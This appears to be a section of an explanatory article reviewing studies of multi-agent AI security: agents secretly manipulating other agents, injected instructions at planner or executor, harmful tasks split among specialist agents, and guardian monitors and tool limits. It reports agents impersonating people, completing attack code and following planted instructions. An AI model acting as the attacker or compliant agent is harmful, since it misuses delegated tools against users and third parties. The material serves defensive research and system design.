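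*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) measures how often one agent can get another to misuse its powers. The researchers simulated a travel agency, a personal assistant, a financial newspaper, a software company and a debate. In the first four, the software gave each tool only to the relevant agent. For example, only the messaging agent could send messages. The researchers told one agent to keep doing its job while secretly working towards a harmful action that another agent would have to carry out. In one run, a recommender agent got the messaging agent to write to a film star in the name of a former president.

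All the agents in a run used the same model, and each took a turn as the attacker. Depending on the model, the attacker succeeded from at least one position for between 40% and 82% of the 238 harmful actions. An attacker in a single, randomly chosen position would succeed less often.

Planners, the newspaper's chief editor and the software company's CEO were the most effective attackers. Specialists such as weather agents, researchers and browsers were less effective and harder to manipulate. Nöther and colleagues hypothesize that this reflects the agents' power, since other agents normally receive delegated tasks from a planner, but a dangerous request from a weather agent would be unusual.

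An agent's position alone could produce the same ranking of attackers. In the software company, agents other than the CEO can write only to the CEO. A malicious CEO has to persuade only the agent with the tool, while a malicious tester has to persuade the CEO first. If persuading each agent works 70% of the time, the CEO succeeds in 70% of attempts and the tester in 49%, even if no agent gives the CEO's requests extra weight.

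The published attack prompts differ too. In the personal-assistant team, the specialists' prompts list colleagues from the travel team, whereas the planner's prompt also includes the correct list. This may have made those specialists weaker attackers. The study therefore holds the model constant but does not separate the effect of a role's title from the effects of its position, tools and prompt. A cleaner test of the power explanation would swap only the titles.

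The researchers also planted fixed instructions without using a malicious agent. These succeeded in 36% to 64% of cases when they came with the user's request and in 14% to 59% when they came in a tool's output. Instructions in a tool's output needed an extra handoff, because the agent that read the output had to pass them on.

### Faults that enter at the planner or the executor

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PEAR*, compared entry points in a system of two agents. The planner could inspect the user's accounts and files but not change them. It wrote a plan, and the executor carried it out with tools for jobs such as bank transfers and calendar entries. While the system worked on 84 ordinary tasks, the researchers added a harmful instruction to one of three messages. The table shows how often the harmful action followed:

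| Where the instruction entered | Agent that read it | GPT pair | Gemini pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's first input | Planner | 82% | 89% |
| The plan sent to the executor | Executor | 61% | 85% |
| The executor's report | Planner | 76% | 78% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that attacks on the planner are more effective, probably because a corrupted plan affects every later step. But they count the third kind of attack as an attack on the executor, even though the planner is the agent that reads the report. The direct comparison is in the first two rows, where the gap is 21 percentage points for the GPT pair and 3 for the Gemini pair.

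The GPT pair used GPT-5-mini as the planner and GPT-5-nano as the executor, so part of its gap could come from the difference in models. The Gemini pair is a better test of position because it used Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles. When the researchers altered an agent's system prompt instead of a message, the Gemini pair took the harmful action about 85% of the time, whichever agent they attacked. It leaked private data 77% of the time when they attacked the planner and 63% when they attacked the executor. Perhaps leaks require several steps more often than harmful actions do, and the planner is better placed to arrange them.

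The planner had no tool for taking a harmful action, so the executor took the action for it in every successful attack of that kind. A read-only agent can therefore do as much damage as one with such tools if an executor follows its plans.

Weak planners also hurt performance more than weak executors when there was no attack. The system completed about 30% of the ordinary tasks when Gemini 2.0 Flash was the planner and either Gemini 2.0 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Flash was the executor. It completed about 50% when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the planner and Gemini 2.0 Flash was the executor. Some of this difference may exist because the weak executor had a stronger partner than the weak planner did.

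### Dividing a harmful task among roles

A harmful request can also come from the user, and dividing the work among several agents could make it easier or harder to stop. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, tested this with 100 harmful browser tasks, 160 requests for malicious code and 44 harmful desktop tasks, along with ordinary tasks of each type. They compared 13 arrangements of agents, all running on GPT-4o in the main tests. A language model judged whether the system refused, partly completed or fully completed each harmful task.

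The first comparison varied the roles. In the simplest team, a planner gave one executor a broad goal or a detailed plan. In another, the planner sent one action at a time and saw the result before choosing the next. In the remaining teams, an orchestrator sent instructions to two, three or four specialists, each with only some of the tools. In a team with four browser specialists, for example, one could only click and another could only fill in forms.

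The second comparison kept the four specialists but changed how they communicated. They worked under an orchestrator, in a fixed chain, or in a network where any agent could delegate to any other. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that each arrangement completed:

| Arrangement | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| Planner and executor, broad goal | 5% | 14% | 2% |
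| Planner and executor, detailed plan | 5% | 23% | 5% |
| Planner and executor, one action at a time | 3% | 25% | 2% |
| Orchestrator and two specialists | 38% | 26% | 5% |
| Orchestrator and three specialists | 27% | 24% | 7% |
| Orchestrator and four specialists | 31% | 18% | 9% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16% | 43% | 16% |
| Network of four specialists | 7% | 21% | 14% |

On browser tasks, a planner with one executor completed fewer harmful tasks than a single agent, but an orchestrator with specialists completed about three times as many. On code tasks, every team did worse than the single agent. The desktop results are less certain because the figures of 5% and 9% are based on just two and four tasks.

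In the third comparison, agents could see their own earlier reasoning or the whole team's history. Counting these variants, the teams completed more harmful tasks than the single agent in 27 of 36 cases. No arrangement was safest for all three kinds of task.

The choice of model often made a larger difference. With an orchestrator and four browser specialists, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 1% of the harmful tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 3% and Qwen3-VL completed 37%. GPT-5.4 completed at most 1% of the harmful code tasks in any arrangement, but 7% to 16% of the desktop ones. The large effects in the table may therefore not apply to models with stronger safety training.

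### Whether any agent judges the whole task

Hagag and colleagues attribute the results to a "responsibility gap". The specialists receive isolated instructions that don't reveal the harm, and the orchestrator divides up the task without judging it. In one example, a single agent refused to write an email that impersonated a supplier to obtain confidential details. When a team was given the same task, the orchestrator told a form-filling agent what to put in each field and told another agent to click "send".

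The browser results support the explanation about the orchestrator more than the one about the specialists. The single agent refused 75% of the harmful browser tasks at the planning stage. A planner with one executor refused 82% to 94%, but an orchestrator with four specialists refused 45%. The orchestrator always received the user's full request, just as the single agent did, so what the specialists could see cannot explain why it refused less often. The orchestrator's prompt may explain the difference, because it instructed the model to decide which specialist to use next, which might have made the model less likely to consider whether to do the task at all.

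The specialists probably caught fewer harmful tasks because each saw only a small part of the task. When the orchestrator let a task through, the four browser specialists stopped it about 4% of the time and the four code specialists about 43%. An instruction to write part of an attack program shows more of the task's purpose than an instruction to click a button.

But giving the specialists more information did not reliably help. When every agent could see the team's full history of actions and reasoning, the browser specialists still refused 2% of the harmful tasks, and the team completed 33% of them, up from 31%. In the code team, completions rose from 18% to 24%, which could be due to chance. An agent whose only job is to click may still treat the task as someone else's decision, even when it can see the whole task.

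The code team's reviewer did not screen for harm either. Its prompt asked it to check whether the code was correct and complete, so in one run it confirmed that an attack program worked as specified. None of the prompts asked an agent to judge whether the request was harmful. Hagag and colleagues also did not test dedicated monitors, so their results do not show whether giving one agent that job would solve the problem.

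The main comparisons use the same model, but the specialist teams differ from the others in wording, tools and visible context all at once. The agents in the chain were always in the same order, so the results cannot show whether a reviewer would do better at the beginning than near the end.

### What the 17-fold and 4-fold figures measure

An orchestrator might catch its workers' mistakes. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for agents under an orchestrator. If a single agent fails 30% of its tasks, the 17.2 figure cannot mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often, because their failure rate would exceed 100%.

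The two figures are estimates of the extra computation that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' execution records. For failed tasks, Kim and colleagues use a separate measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which they put at about 1.1 to 1.3.

The ratio of a team's failure rate to a single agent's varies a lot between tasks. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, the single agent failed 43% of the time, the orchestrated team 72% (a ratio of 1.7) and the independent team 83% (1.9). On financial analysis, the single agent failed 65% of the time and the orchestrated team 37%, a ratio of 0.6. These figures are averages across nine models, and every arrangement had the same tools and a matched computing budget.

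*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares the 17.2 and 4.4 figures with a theoretical limit on failure rates. It assumes that n workers make errors independently, each with probability p, and that the team fails if at least one error survives. The team's probability of failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np. Under these assumptions, 17-fold amplification would require at least 18 workers.

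If an orchestrator catches a share d of the errors, the limit falls to n(1 − d) times p. The published figures don't show how large d is, because they measure extra computation and not failure rates. If they did measure failure rates, the larger figure, which is about 3.9 times the smaller, would fit an orchestrator that catches about three-quarters of its workers' errors.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of having an orchestrator. In the independent teams, the aggregator joined the agents' outputs without comparing them. An aggregator that checked for disagreements might have provided some of the same benefit without directing the agents' work.

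### Which votes to check

When several agents answer the same question, a close vote suggests that the answer needs checking. Suppose five agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and the system accepts the majority's answer:

| Vote | Share of questions | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 33% | 0.1% |
| 4–1 | 42% | 1.5% |
| 3–2 | 26% | 20% |

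The majority is wrong on about 6% of all questions, and 88% of those errors come from 3–2 votes. An approver who has time to check about a quarter of the answers against a reliable source will find 88% of the errors by checking the 3–2 votes, compared with about 26% by checking the same number at random.

This advantage shrinks if the agents share a source. Suppose that on 5% of the questions, all five read the same false page and give the same wrong answer. About 14% of the unanimous votes are then wrong. Checking the 3–2 votes finds only 46% of the errors and none of those that came from the shared page, whereas random checks would find some of them.

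Checking close votes works better than random checking as long as the close votes are wrong more often than the average answer. In this example, random checking becomes better once the false page affects more than about 15% of the questions. A developer who doesn't know how often agents share a source could check mostly close votes, plus a random sample of unanimous ones.

Five reports based on one page are only one piece of evidence. Likewise, a majority vote barely helped with the misleading social-media feeds described earlier, where every response was based on the same feed.

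### Limits that software enforces

Software can refuse an action even when every agent in the pipeline has accepted a false claim, but this helps only if the software restricts the right thing. In most of the teams that Nöther and colleagues tested, it already restricted each tool to the relevant agent, and attackers still got that agent to use it. The specialists in the study by Hagag and colleagues also had restricted tools, but each team as a whole kept all of them. The following results compare a single agent with an orchestrator and four specialists:

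| Model and tasks | Harmful tasks completed: single agent | Harmful tasks completed: specialists | Ordinary tasks completed: single agent | Ordinary tasks completed: specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, browser | 10% | 31% | 93% | 98% |
| GPT-4o, code | 9% | 18% | 58% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4, browser | 0% | 3% | 98% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4, code | 0% | 0% | 66% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, desktop | 11% | 7% | 42% | 22% |
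| GPT-5-mini, desktop | 5% | 5% | 20% | 10% |

Restricting each agent's tools did not reliably reduce harm, and agents with restricted tools did about half as much useful work on the desktop. GPT-5.4 completed three harmful desktop tasks instead of five, but this difference is too small to show a benefit. The prompts and visible information also changed, so the figures do not measure the effect of the tool restrictions alone.

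To stop a confused deputy, the software would have to check each action against both the agent's own permissions and what the user authorised. It cannot simply require the requesting agent to have the same power, because planners often delegate actions they cannot take themselves.

Hagag and colleagues mention two relevant designs but did not test either. In a plan-then-execute system, the planner fixes the steps before any agent reads outside material, so an instruction on a web page cannot add a step such as a payment. It could still change the content of a permitted step, for example by putting a false figure in a report. The design also does not protect against an instruction that arrives with the original request, which was the most effective entry point in the tests by Dong and colleagues.

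A capability-based system attaches permissions to data or tools, and ordinary software checks them before each action. These checks could stop an agent from sending a confidential file to an address that came from a web page. Like the verification status discussed earlier, the permissions have to stay outside any text that a model can rewrite. Both designs make some legitimate work harder, because users sometimes want outside text to determine the next step, such as when they ask an agent to read a colleague's email and do whatever the colleague requests.

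An approver that can stop the whole system is more flexible. Nöther and colleagues tested a "guardian" agent that read every message between agents and ended the run if it judged the sender malicious. The guardian reduced the rate of successful attacks by 27% for GPT-4.1, 30% for Command-R, 55% for Llama 70B and 63% for Mistral.

When there was no attacker, the guardian did not measurably worsen the team's work. Over 500 runs per team, a language model rated the results at 3.67 out of 5 with the guardian and 3.56 without it. The guardian's prompt instructed it to object only if it was absolutely sure, which probably kept false alarms low but let some attacks through. The average rating does not show how many legitimate runs the guardian ended.

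The software always stops a run when the guardian objects, but a language model still decides whether to object. For actions that are hard to reverse, a fixed rule can limit the damage without relying on that decision. The school could require a person to approve any order above £200 and cap the purchasing agent's monthly spending. The agent might still buy filters because of an instruction on a seller's page, but the school would know in advance the most it could lose.
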